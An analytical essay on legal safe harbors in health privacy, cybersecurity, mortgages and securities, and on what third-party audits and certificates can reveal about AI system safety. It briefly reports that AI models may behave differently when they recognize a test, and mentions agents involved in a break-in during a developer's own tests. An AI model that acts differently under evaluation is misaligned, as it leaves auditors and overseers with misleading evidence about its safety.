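American health privacy rules, which come from a 1996 law known as HIPAA, allow an unusually direct comparison between a fixed list and a judgment on the facts. The rules stop applying to patient records once a hospital or insurer has "de-identified" them, which it can do in either of two ways.

Under the safe harbor method, an organization removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, photographs of faces, exact dates and most of the ZIP code. It must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify a patient from what remains. Under the expert method, a person with suitable statistical training examines the particular data and documents why the risk of identification is very small. The expert's decision depends on all the circumstances, but it comes before the data are released rather than after an accident.

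The list works well against the attack its drafters had in mind, matching a patient's age, sex and location with a public register. Benitez and Malin (2010) estimated in *Evaluating Re-identification Risks with Respect to the HIPAA Privacy Rule* that 0.01% to 0.25% of a state's population would be uniquely identifiable from such details after safe harbor treatment, compared with 10% to 60% for a type of research file that keeps dates and fuller locations and may be used only under a contract. *Harder Than You Think* (Kwok and Lafky, 2011) describes an actual attack on 15,000 safe harbor records, in which a team correctly identified two patients, or about 0.013%.

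The list gives less protection when people can be identified from information it leaves out. Yoo, Thaler and colleagues (2018), in *Risks to Patient Privacy*, compared hospital records from Maine and Vermont with local news stories about accidents and illnesses. The stories gave details that are not on the list, such as the type of injury and the hospital. Even after the researchers reduced the records to the safe harbor standard, 3.2% of the people named in the Maine stories and 10.6% of those in the Vermont stories matched a single hospital record. These percentages can't be compared with the earlier ones, because they cover only people who had been in the news. But a good expert might have noticed this danger, which checking the records against the list would not reveal.

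Organizations do not have to report which method they use, so nobody has a full count. Malin, Benitez and Masys wrote in *Never Too Old for Anonymity* (2011) that many relied on the safe harbor and few used the expert method, because hardly any procedures for it had been published. Yet they showed that the expert method could produce more useful data at no greater risk. For example, a hospital could keep the exact ages of patients over 89, which the safe harbor forbids, if it made other details less precise.

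This matches the theory's prediction that organizations will accept a less suitable rule if they know what it requires and the alternative is uncertain. It also suggests that publishing worked examples of good expert judgments would be an inexpensive way to make the flexible method more predictable without giving anyone immunity. The federal health department issued guidance on both methods in 2012, but nobody seems to have counted how many organizations changed method afterward.

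### State safe harbors for cybersecurity

Since 2018, several states have protected businesses with good security programs from some of the legal consequences of a data breach. These laws are the nearest existing model for an AI safe harbor because they protect companies in private lawsuits and often refer to the same standards bodies.

Ohio's law, the first of its kind, gives a business sued for failing to prevent a data breach an affirmative defense if it had a written security program that reasonably conformed to a recognized framework, such as NIST's or the ISO 27000 series. The program must suit the size of the business and the sensitivity of its data. If the framework changes, the business has a year to update its program. Ohio does not require a certificate, so the business has to prove in court that its program conformed, which leaves much for a judge or jury to decide.

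Later laws vary both the requirement and the protection.

| State and year | What the business must do | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio (2018) | Maintain and follow a written program that reasonably conforms to a recognized framework | Affirmative defense to tort claims over a breach |
| Utah (2021) | Similar | Affirmative defense, unless the business knew of the threat and failed to act in reasonable time |
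| Connecticut (2021) | Similar | No punitive damages, except for gross negligence or willful misconduct |
| Iowa (2023) | Similar, with a test that compares the program's cost with the expected loss | Affirmative defense to tort claims over a breach |
| Tennessee (2024) | Nothing | No liability in class actions, except for gross negligence or willful misconduct |
| Texas (2025) | Have fewer than 250 employees and a program suited to its size | No punitive damages |
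| Oklahoma (2025) | Use reasonable safeguards and give notice of the breach | No civil penalties from the state |

Under Utah's exception, a business with a conforming program still cannot ignore a danger it knows about. But as with the RISE Act, it has little extra reason to look for dangers.

Iowa's law, unusually, refers to spending. It treats a program as large enough if it costs at least as much as the "maximum probable loss," which is the possible damage multiplied by its probability. In the earlier numerical example, safety spending equals the remaining expected harm at about $9.5 million, close to the ideal of $9 million, but the two figures could be far apart if spending reduced harm at a different rate. The business also makes the calculation itself, and a program can be expensive without being effective.

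Texas bases its requirements on how many employees a business has. A business with fewer than 20 needs only simple measures, such as a password policy and staff training. One with 20 to 99 must follow a basic set of controls from the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit, and one with 100 to 249 must follow a full framework. The protection applies in private lawsuits, unlike the defense in Texas's AI law.

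Florida's legislature passed a broader bill in 2024, which would have protected businesses and local governments from liability if they substantially complied with security standards and the state's notification law. Governor Ron DeSantis vetoed it that June, arguing in his veto letter that such broad protection would encourage businesses to do the minimum and might leave consumers without an adequate remedy after a breach. California's Senate Judiciary Committee made much the same argument against SB 813 a year later. The objection is weaker against the Texas law, because a careless business there still has to pay for the harm it causes.

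No published study seems to measure whether any of these laws changed the number of breaches or what businesses spend on security. Businesses do not register for the protection, so researchers cannot easily tell who has adopted a program because of it. Large companies usually run one security program for the whole country, so comparing states would reveal little, as with drug safety in Michigan.

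Texas offers a better opportunity because researchers could compare businesses just below 250 employees with those just above, before and after the law took effect in September 2025. They could also check whether businesses bunch at 19 or 99 employees to avoid the next set of requirements. The law's effect may be small, because breach victims seldom win punitive damages and federal courts dismiss many breach suits when plaintiffs can't show that a criminal misused the data. Researchers would need to test the businesses' security directly, since breach notices omit intrusions that businesses failed to detect.

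## What happened with safe harbors in finance?

Home loans provide better evidence than data breaches, because lenders record the terms of every loan and whether the borrower keeps up the payments. One federal rule also gives some mortgages a full safe harbor, some a rebuttable presumption and the rest no protection, so researchers can compare how lenders treat each kind. Two older safe harbors protect executives who sell shares in their own companies and companies that publish forecasts, if they prepare the right document in advance.

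### The duty to check that a borrower can repay

Before the 2008 financial crisis, many American lenders made mortgages with little or no proof of the borrower's income. Of the mortgages made in 2006, 13% were at least 60 days behind within two years, compared with an average of 3.6% for those made from 2000 to 2004. Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which requires lenders to make a "reasonable and good faith determination," based on verified documents, that the borrower can repay. A lender that fails to do so can owe damages, and the borrower can raise the failure as a defense against foreclosure.

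The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) wrote the detailed rule, which took effect in January 2014. The rule lists eight factors that lenders must consider but does not specify how to weigh them. A court may therefore have to decide, years later, whether a lender's check was good enough.

Lenders can avoid most of that uncertainty by making a "qualified mortgage." The loan's term cannot exceed 30 years, its balance cannot grow over time, and its points and fees generally cannot exceed 3% of the amount borrowed. Under the original rule, the borrower's monthly debt payments also could not exceed 43% of monthly income.

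The strength of the protection depends on how the loan's price compares with a benchmark rate for borrowers with good credit. If a qualified mortgage is priced less than 1.5 percentage points above the benchmark, the law conclusively presumes that the lender did its duty. If it is priced higher, the borrower can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the payments left too little to live on.

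| | Original rule (2014) | Revised rule (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Main test for a qualified mortgage | Debt payments of no more than 43% of income | Price less than 2.25 points above the benchmark |
| Full safe harbor | Qualified mortgages less than 1.5 points above the benchmark | Same |
| Rebuttable presumption | Qualified mortgages 1.5 points or more above it | Qualified mortgages from 1.5 to just under 2.25 points above it |
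| No presumption | All other loans | All other loans |

The table gives the limits for ordinary first mortgages. Until the revision, a temporary exemption also let loans above the 43% limit qualify if they could be sold to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies that buy mortgages from lenders. The loans that lost protection were therefore mainly those that exceeded the 43% limit and were too large for either company to buy ("jumbo" mortgages).

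### What lenders did at the 43% limit

The rule hardly changed the market as a whole. According to the CFPB's *Ability-to-Repay and Qualified Mortgage Rule Assessment Report* (2019), 97% to 99% of loans made in 2013 would already have met the new conditions. This fits the prediction that the effect of a safe harbor depends on the gap between its requirements and what companies already do.

Jumbo loans, by contrast, showed clear evidence of bunching at the 43% limit. In *Regulating Household Leverage*, DeFusco, Johnson and Mondragon (2019) estimated how many jumbo loans there would have been at each level of debt without the rule, using the pattern before 2014 and adjusting for changes among smaller loans, which the exemption covered. They compared this estimate with actual lending in 2014 and found that about 20% of the jumbo loans that would have been above 43% had moved to the limit or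 just below it, and another 15% had disappeared.

Borrowers who still got loans above the limit paid 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points more in interest, or about $1,700 to $2,600 over five years. That increase was far too small to have deterred so many borrowers, so DeFusco and colleagues concluded that lenders had cut back on these loans. The fall was largest among lenders that relied on brokers or other outsiders to collect borrowers' documents, and so had the most reason to worry about whether the paperwork would stand up in court.

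*The Effects of the Ability-to-Repay / Qualified Mortgage Rule on Mortgage Lending* (Hizmo and Sherlund, 2018), a Federal Reserve staff study, followed the market for longer. It found that the share of large loans above the limit fell by about 60% in the first year, while their interest rates hardly changed. Over the next few years the share recovered almost completely, but the loans became more expensive. In October 2018 the typical rate offered to one kind of jumbo borrower was 5.04% with debt payments at 43% of income and 5.76% at 44%. The two rates were identical for smaller loans, which were exempt.

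Hizmo and Sherlund suggest that lenders first refused loans whose legal risk they could not judge, then learned what the risk cost and charged for it. If so, some of the damage from an uncertain standard is temporary. But their data came mostly from small lenders, and the nine larger lenders that the CFPB studied recovered more slowly. From 2014 to 2016, the rule eliminated 63% to 70% of the home purchase loans that those nine would otherwise have approved for unprotected borrowers above the limit. The lost loans were only 1.5% to 2% of all the nine lenders' home purchase loans, and some of the borrowers may have found another lender.

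### Did lenders make safer loans?

Lenders facing open-ended liability could check borrowers more carefully, charge more or refuse to lend. The CFPB found that the nine lenders cut approvals for unprotected borrowers at every level of income and credit score, and that the average applicant they turned down had a better credit score than before. Yet late payments on unprotected loans did not fall. The bureau concluded that lenders were probably avoiding lawsuits rather than weeding out people who couldn't repay.

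One comparison is more favorable to open-ended liability. Among unprotected loans above the limit, the share seriously behind on payments stayed at 0.6%. Among similar loans that qualified through the exemption, that share rose from 0.6% to 1.0%. Lenders may have been more careful where borrowers could sue them. But Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loosened some of their conditions in this period, which could explain the difference.

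The bunching probably did little for safety. DeFusco and colleagues found little sign that jumbo loans from 2005 to 2008 that were above 43% defaulted more often than those just below. They estimated that the same shift in lending would have reduced defaults in the crisis only slightly. Lenders moved borrowers below a limit that regulators could check easily, but the limit did not separate good jumbo loans from bad ones.

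The evidence for the rule's other conditions was stronger. Between 50% and 60% of the 2005–2007 mortgages that went into foreclosure within two years had features that the rule restricts, such as low initial payments that later jumped. Lenders had largely stopped offering such loans before 2014, so the rule's main benefit may be to keep them from coming back. That benefit would be hard to measure before the next lending boom.

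### The line between full immunity and a presumption

If lenders cared a great deal about the difference between full immunity and a rebuttable presumption, they should have cut the price of loans just over the 1.5-point threshold to bring them under it. The CFPB compared prices in 2013 and 2014, using about 60,000 loans from its examinations of lenders, and found no cluster of loans just below the threshold. Lenders also kept making the more expensive loans, which remained under 4% of loans for ordinary houses and more than three-quarters of loans for factory-built homes.

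The bureau's explanation was that a 2008 Federal Reserve rule had already required lenders to check the borrower's ability to repay on loans above almost the same threshold. Lenders may have adjusted to that threshold years before 2013, and a comparison of 2013 with 2014 would miss any bunching that already existed. The result therefore may not mean that a presumption is worth nearly as much to a lender as immunity.

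Interest rates don't settle the question either. In a sample of private mortgage securities, loans with only a rebuttable presumption had interest rates 1 percentage point higher than similar loans with full immunity, and unprotected loans had rates 1.19 points higher. But the sample had only 165 loans with a rebuttable presumption, and loans fall into that group because they are expensive.

Later figures show that few loans are near the threshold. Fratantoni, Seiler and Kan (2021) estimated in *MBA Chart of the Week, Sept. 24, 2021*, written for a lenders' trade group, that 98.5% of recent 30-year loans were cheap enough for the full safe harbor and 1.2% for the presumption. They wrote that many lenders preferred to stay inside the safe harbor because of the legal risk. Most of those borrowers had good enough credit to get a cheap loan anyway, so the percentages alone do not prove that legal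 risk kept lenders inside the safe harbor.

The reaction at the 43% limit is easier to see, but fear of lawsuits explains only part of it, because separate rules also made some investors hold more capital against unprotected loans. The evidence suggests that losing all protection mattered a lot to lenders, but nobody has cleanly measured how much more immunity matters to them than a presumption. The mortgage evidence therefore doesn't prove that only full immunity would persuade AI developers to seek certification.

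### Why the bureau dropped the 43% limit

Contrary to the CFPB's expectations, careful lenders did not build a large market for loans outside the safe harbor, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did not shrink. The two companies' share of smaller home purchase loans rose slightly after the rule began, from 69% to 70%, and lenders relied on the exemption for more and more loans above the limit.

One attraction was that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac gave clearer and more current guidance. The bureau's instructions for calculating income and debt filled 11 pages and never changed. Fannie Mae's guidance on the same subjects ran to 108 pages and Freddie Mac's to 125, and both companies updated theirs often. In a CFPB survey, about a third of the lenders that answered the question said their approved borrowers were sometimes or often unable to produce the documents the bureau's version required.

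The exemption also let the two companies change which loans the safe harbor covered, because a loan generally qualified if either company could buy it. In July 2017 Fannie Mae relaxed its conditions for borrowers with high debts. Loans to borrowers whose debt payments exceeded 45% of their income rose from 6% of its purchases in June to 19% in December, more than the company had expected. It tightened the conditions again the following March. An AI certifier that writes its own standards could likewise widen a safe harbor without any decision by legislators.

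The exemption was due to expire in January 2021. The CFPB's *Qualified Mortgage Definition under the Truth in Lending Act (Regulation Z)* estimates that about 957,000 loans made in 2018, or 16% of first mortgages, would have lost their status without it. The bureau extended the exemption and replaced the 43% limit with the 2.25-point price cap. Lenders must still verify income and consider debts, but no single ratio disqualifies a borrower. The revision took effect on March 1, 2021, but lenders could keep using the old test until October 2022.

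The bureau argued that price is a strong and "more holistic" sign of whether a borrower can repay, according to *CFPB Delays Mandatory Compliance Date for General QM Rule* (2021), a notice from the National Association of Home Builders. Price has an advantage over a checklist because a lender that doubts a borrower usually charges more, even if it couldn't prove its doubts to a regulator. But lenders set the price, and in a boom they may underprice risk. The safe harbor would then cover more bad loans just when borrowers most need protection.

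Some consumer advocates wanted an even wider safe harbor. In a joint comment, the Center for Responsible Lending (2020) asked for full immunity for loans up to 2 points above the benchmark and a presumption for loans up to 3 points above it. It also asked that lenders that discriminate on price be denied the safe harbor. This position differs from that of the consumer groups that fought SB 813, partly because borrowers are also harmed when lenders refuse them.

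The bureau also created a way for lenders to earn the full safe harbor later, for certain loans that they keep for three years and that the borrower pays reliably. DS News reported on research that supports this approach. Expensive loans that did well in their first three years had serious problems less often afterwards than safe-harbor loans that had started badly. The rule gives lenders a reason to choose borrowers well at the start, since they can be sued over a loan until it qualifies.

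The safe harbor may soon expand again. In March 2026 the White House issued an executive order, *Promoting Access to Mortgage Credit*, directing the bureau to consider a broader safe harbor for loans that smaller banks keep on their books. In June the bureau sent a request for public comments on mortgage rules to the White House for review, as Furlan Nunes (2026) reported in *CFPB to explore mortgage rule changes as RFI heads to OMB*.

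### Executives' trading plans

Executives often receive much of their pay in shares and need to sell some, but selling while they know important unpublished news is illegal insider trading. In 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 10b5-1, which gives executives an affirmative defense. An executive can adopt a written plan that fixes the amounts, prices and dates of future trades, or a formula for them. If the executive had no inside information when adopting the plan, later trades under it are lawful even if the executive has learned bad news by then.

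A court can easily check the plan's text and date but would find it much harder to establish what the executive knew on that date. The theory therefore predicts that some executives would meet the rule's formal requirements while defeating its purpose.

In *SEC Rule 10b5-1 and Insiders' Strategic Trade*, Jagolinzer (2009) found signs of exactly that. Planned sales tended to come after the share price had done well and before it did poorly. A plan that sells whenever the price reaches a certain level would explain the rise before a sale but not the fall after it. If plans worked as intended, prices should not move in any particular direction after planned sales. In an early version of the study, executives' planned trades beat the market by about 6% over six months, compared with about 2% for colleagues who traded without plans.

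Jagolinzer also found that many executives adopted plans shortly before their companies announced bad news, and found some evidence that they canceled plans before good news. Canceling a plan is not a trade, so the ban on insider trading does not directly cover it. An executive could therefore adopt a plan to sell and then cancel it if the company's prospects improved.

*Gaming the System* (Larcker, Lynch, Quinn and colleagues, 2021) examined more than 20,000 trading plans from 2016 to 2020 and identified three warning signs: a short wait before the first trade, a plan for only one trade, and a first trade before the company's next earnings announcement. About 14% of the plans began trading within 30 days and 39% within 60, and about half covered a single trade. Sales under plans with these features tended to avoid losses. This pattern suggests that a minority of executives abused the plans,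 though it cannot prove what any one of them knew.

The SEC tightened the rule in December 2022. Directors and officers must now wait at least 90 days after adopting a plan before the first trade, and up to 120 if the company has not yet reported its results for the quarter. They must certify that they have no inside information, and they can generally use only one single-trade plan a year. Companies must disclose each quarter which directors and officers adopted or ended plans. These changes closely match the warning signs, but they still regulate what outsiders can check. If the theory is right, first trades should now bunch soon after the waiting period ends, and an executive who knows of trouble more than four months away could still profit.

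The defense was never absolute. In 2024 a jury convicted Terren Peizer, a former chairman of the health company Ontrak, of insider trading in the first American criminal case based entirely on the use of trading plans. Peizer had started selling shares almost immediately after adopting his plans in 2021. If a properly written plan gave full immunity, prosecutors could not have brought the case.

### Companies' forecasts

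Before 1995, a company that predicted higher profits and then missed the target could expect shareholders to sue, so many companies preferred to say little about the future. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects public companies from private suits over forward-looking statements, such as sales forecasts. It does not protect them from the SEC, and it excludes some statements, including those made in an initial public offering.

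A company can qualify in two main ways. It qualifies if it attaches "meaningful cautionary statements" that identify important reasons the forecast might prove wrong, or if shareholders fail to prove that it knew the forecast was false. Because the statute joins these conditions with "or," several federal appeals courts have concluded that a company with good enough warnings is protected even if its managers knew the forecast was false.

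Critics object that this lets companies lie. Suppose a company forecasts 15% growth while its managers privately expect sales to fall. If the company has listed the important risks, an investor's suit may fail even if an email proves what the managers expected. Defenders reply that investors can use the warnings to judge how far to trust the forecast, and that inquiring into managers' beliefs would bring back the long, expensive lawsuits that Congress wanted to stop.

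The safe harbor's protection depends largely on which warnings count as meaningful. In *Asher v. Baxter International* (2004), a federal appeals court let shareholders proceed against a medical products company because the court could not tell, before seeing internal documents, whether the warnings covered the main risks the company knew about. Courts have also held that a warning that something might happen doesn't count if it has already happened. Both approaches make what the company knew relevant again, but they also make the safe harbor less certain and more expensive to use.

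The act seems to have increased disclosure. Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001), in *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms*, studied 523 companies and found that in the first year after the act, more of them issued forecasts and the average number of forecasts per company rose. The increase was greater at companies with a higher risk of being sued, as the theory predicts. The forecasts did not become noticeably less accurate. But one year in one booming industry is a short test, and average accuracy would not reveal a few deliberate lies.

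Evidence on the warnings is mixed. In *Carrot or Stick?*, Nelson and Pritchard (2016) found that companies at greater risk of lawsuits warned of more risks, revised their warnings more from year to year and wrote them more readably. Other companies caught up after the SEC made the warnings compulsory in 2005. But in *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?*, Cazier, McMullin and Treu (2021) found that courts and regulators were less likely to criticize long, standardized warnings. This gives companies a reason to add text whether or not it helps investors.

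The RISE Act would have created a similar incentive in AI by protecting developers that published their products' known limitations. A developer might have listed every imaginable failure, leaving a doctor to guess which ones were likely. In the dosing case, the hospital would have learned much less from a general warning that the model "may be less accurate for some patients" than from a test result for newborns.

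### How long each rule took to change

Companies and executives responded to all three rules much faster than regulators corrected them. Mortgage lenders and technology companies changed their behavior within a year, and thousands of executives were using trading plans within about five years. Suspicious returns on those plans were public knowledge by 2006, but the SEC did not impose a waiting period until 2022.

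Part of the delay came from poor information. Companies did not have to announce executives' plans, and many of the forms that gave adoption dates reached the SEC on paper. Larcker and colleagues could identify specific warning signs only after assembling thousands of these records. Mortgage regulators, by contrast, already had detailed loan data and could ask lenders for more.

The mortgage rule also had deadlines. Dodd-Frank required the CFPB to publish an assessment within five years, and the CFPB had to make a decision soon afterwards because the exemption was about to end. Neither Rule 10b5-1 nor the safe harbor for forecasts had an expiry date, and Congress has left the central terms of the forecast safe harbor alone for three decades despite the objection about knowing lies. The mortgage deadlines made the CFPB compare the safe harbor's results with its original expectations, which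 neither of the other rules required. A deadline does not guarantee a stricter rule, however, since the mortgage revision was mainly meant to keep loans available.

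## Does a certificate show that an AI system is safe?

Mortgage regulators could compare their rule with detailed records of what borrowers later paid. An AI certifier has to judge a new product before such records exist, relying largely on what the developer shows it. The developer usually also pays the certifier.

### Who pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditor payment comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, plants there that could pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hired and paid the auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution and sent a report to the state regulator. The rules included strong safeguards: auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit a plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.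 Yet the plants, the auditors and the regulator all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010. The new rules made four changes:

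- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor's fee came from a central fund. In the first year it was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

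Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using more honest auditors. The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which were most at risk once the regulator had accurate reports.

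Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one mattered. They argue that the parts depend on one another. A higher fee achieves little if nobody checks the work, and checks are weak if a plant can still choose an auditor known for leniency. Pollution is also easier to recheck than AI safety. A second laboratory can sample the same chimney ten days later, but two competent auditors may disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

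California has adopted only a small part of this. SB 813 bans fees that depend on the result, requires designated auditors to report changes in their funding each year, and requires the state to write procedures for suspending auditors with conflicts of interest, according to the text reprinted by GovBuddy. But the company still chooses the auditor, and the law does not require anyone to repeat a sample of the audits. An auditor known for leniency can therefore expect more customers even if no single fee depends on the result. The law also allows auditors to charge market rates, which in Gujarat were often too low to pay for an honest audit.

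Removing the fee would still leave some conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticizes the independence guidelines of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside testers, for overlooking recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers. Evaluators may also soften a report because they hope the developer will give them access again. Assigning auditors centrally would weaken this motive, since the developer could not choose its next auditor, but an auditor might still hope for a job there.

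### The certified breast implants

An auditor can also follow the rules as it understands them and still certify a dangerous product. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the gel it had declared. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received PIP implants before the product left the market in 2010, according to FDAnews. PIP's notified body, the German testing company TÜV Rheinland, had certified the manufacturer. TÜV maintained that its task was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). PIP had shown its auditors extensive paperwork for the declared gel and hidden everything about the industrial silicone.

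Women sued TÜV in France, and the courts disagreed for years. In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon ordered the company to pay about $3,300 to each woman in the case. Two years later an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed the judgment, and hundreds of women had to pay the money back.

In February 2017, the EU's Court of Justice considered the role of notified bodies, which certify medical devices. According to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), the court found that they have no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records. The court left liability to national courts, which apply different rules, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2017) pointed out. Mezher (2017), in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies*, credits the case with heavily influencing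 the EU's new rules on medical devices.

In October 2018 France's highest court found a narrower reason to hold TÜV responsible. It ruled that the auditors should have investigated further because they had said they checked PIP's raw material records. Jones Day (2019), another law firm, explains that a closer look might have revealed that PIP's purchases of the approved gel did not match the number of implants it sold. In February 2021 the Aix court relied on the same mismatch and ordered TÜV to pay more than 13,000 women €3,000 each in damages, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). Three months later a Paris court cleared the company in the claims of many other plaintiffs, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021). In May 2023, thirteen years after the fraud came to light, the highest court overturned all or part of three appeal courts' judgments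 and sent the dispute to Lyon. TÜV stresses that the criminal courts treated it as one of PIP's victims.

PIP's certificate was evidence about its procedures, but many patients and surgeons presumably took it as evidence about the implants. AI certificates could mislead in the same way, because a developer could satisfy EN 18286, the European standard on quality management, and still sell an unsafe model. The case also suggests that auditors need to compare a company's paperwork with something the company would find hard to fake. For AI, they might compare the computing power a developer used with the training runs it declared.

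### What an AI auditor can see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes labeling audits by how much confidence they justify. It defines a frontier AI audit as one in which outsiders with deep access to confidential information rigorously verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices. Depending on the audit, the auditors could examine a model's internal workings, its training process and records of management decisions, and could interview staff.

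The proposal has four "AI Assurance Levels." At level 1, which the paper describes as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly vouch for a particular system. At level 2, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach level 2 soon. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Only at level 4 could auditors rule out serious deception by the company, so no AI audit available today could rule out a fraud like PIP's.

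Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine the whole company, because a model can do harm before its developer releases it. In the Hugging Face break-in, for example, the agents involved were running in OpenAI's own tests, so an audit limited to products on sale would not have covered them.

Ball, who proposed immunity for certified developers, and Gabriel Weil, who called the shield in Illinois's SB 3444 indefensible, are both among the paper's many listed authors, though being listed does not mean endorsing every claim. The paper does recommend "targeted safe harbors," but for people who do safety research and auditing in good faith, and it adds that these should not leave a liability gap.

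Deep access is of limited use if the law requires auditors to check the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. The group's example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. To avoid these failures, lawmakers would have to decide which harms matter and which AI systems cause them before deciding how much a certificate should count in court.

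### When passing a test says little

How much a pass should reassure anyone depends on how many faults the tests catch. If a share p of models have a serious fault, the audit catches a share d of those, and every sound model passes, the chance that a certified model has a fault is

p × (1 − d) / (1 − p × d)

Suppose one model in ten has a serious fault. If the audit catches 80% of the faulty models, a certified model still has about a 2% chance of having a fault. If it catches only 30%, the chance is about 7%, compared with 10% before the audit. If no test covers a fault, such as the dosing model's error with newborns, the certificate provides no information about it.

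Nobody knows d for AI audits in general, but there are reasons to think it is low for some dangers. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* calls it "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors intend. Assessors also struggle to predict how people will use a system, and experts disagree on which risks matter most. A test of medical knowledge, for instance, may reveal little about what happens when a nurse types a weight in pounds instead of kilograms. Auditors also can't easily score unverifiable effort, which includes some of the most useful safety work.

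Even a good test can stop being informative. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers*, a commentary on a security blog, says that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had "saturated" by August 2026, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to register further improvement. Anthropic's report also disclosed that a gap in one of the company's safeguards against chemical and biological misuse had gone unnoticed for eleven months. A certificate based on an audit just before the gap opened would have been wrong for most of the following year.

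A plant or AI system may also behave differently while it is being tested. Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution controls properly on the day of the visit. AI models may likewise change their behavior when they recognize a test. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, raised this possible weakness in its review of one of Anthropic's safety reports.

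### A year between audits

In November 2026 METR researchers measured how quickly AI models are improving at long tasks, most of them in software. They timed skilled people on each task, then found the length of task that a model completes about half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. A year contains 12 / 3.6, or about 3.3, doublings, so between two annual audits it grows by a factor of

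2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10

If the best models can do three hours of skilled work when auditors write their tests, the best models a year later can do about 30 hours of it. Illinois now requires annual audits. Under the draft Great American AI Act, audits would happen twice a year, but the length of work that models can do would still grow about threefold between them. California's agency has almost sixteen months from the signing of SB 813 to write its criteria for auditors. At the same rate, that length would grow about twentyfold in that time.

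Progress is uneven, and a tenfold increase in task length does not mean ten times the danger. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that models remain weaker at work that requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. This weakness is a reason to be cautious about the forecast, but it also means that auditors can't yet rely on AI to keep their tests up to date.

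A certificate for a narrow product goes out of date more slowly. If the dosing developer doesn't change its model for a year, the certificate still describes the same software, though the hospital may have started using that software on different patients. Certificates go out of date fastest for developers that release a new general-purpose model every few months.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They suggest that each audit list the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when those no longer hold. Auditors would periodically review slow-changing matters such as management, look again after a major release or a serious incident, and monitor the fastest-changing parts of a system automatically. This makes sense for safety, but a developer that could lose its immunity after any software update would have much less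 of the certainty that makes a safe harbor attractive.

### How METR corrected Anthropic's account

Despite these limits, outside reviewers have found problems in a developer's safety reports. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and concluded that its evidence did not adequately support this claim. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no." METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests.

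A more important correction followed that autumn. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). METR could read the private version of the report. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was a speed-up of just under two, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two." In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but judged that the company had understated the acceleration and thought it plausible that the models had already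 crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Since 1.97 is less than two, an auditor who only checked whether the public statement was true might have approved it. METR noticed the problem because it had unusual access. Its staff spent over eleven weeks on a wider study of Anthropic's progress, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though the company let it use Anthropic models for free for the work.

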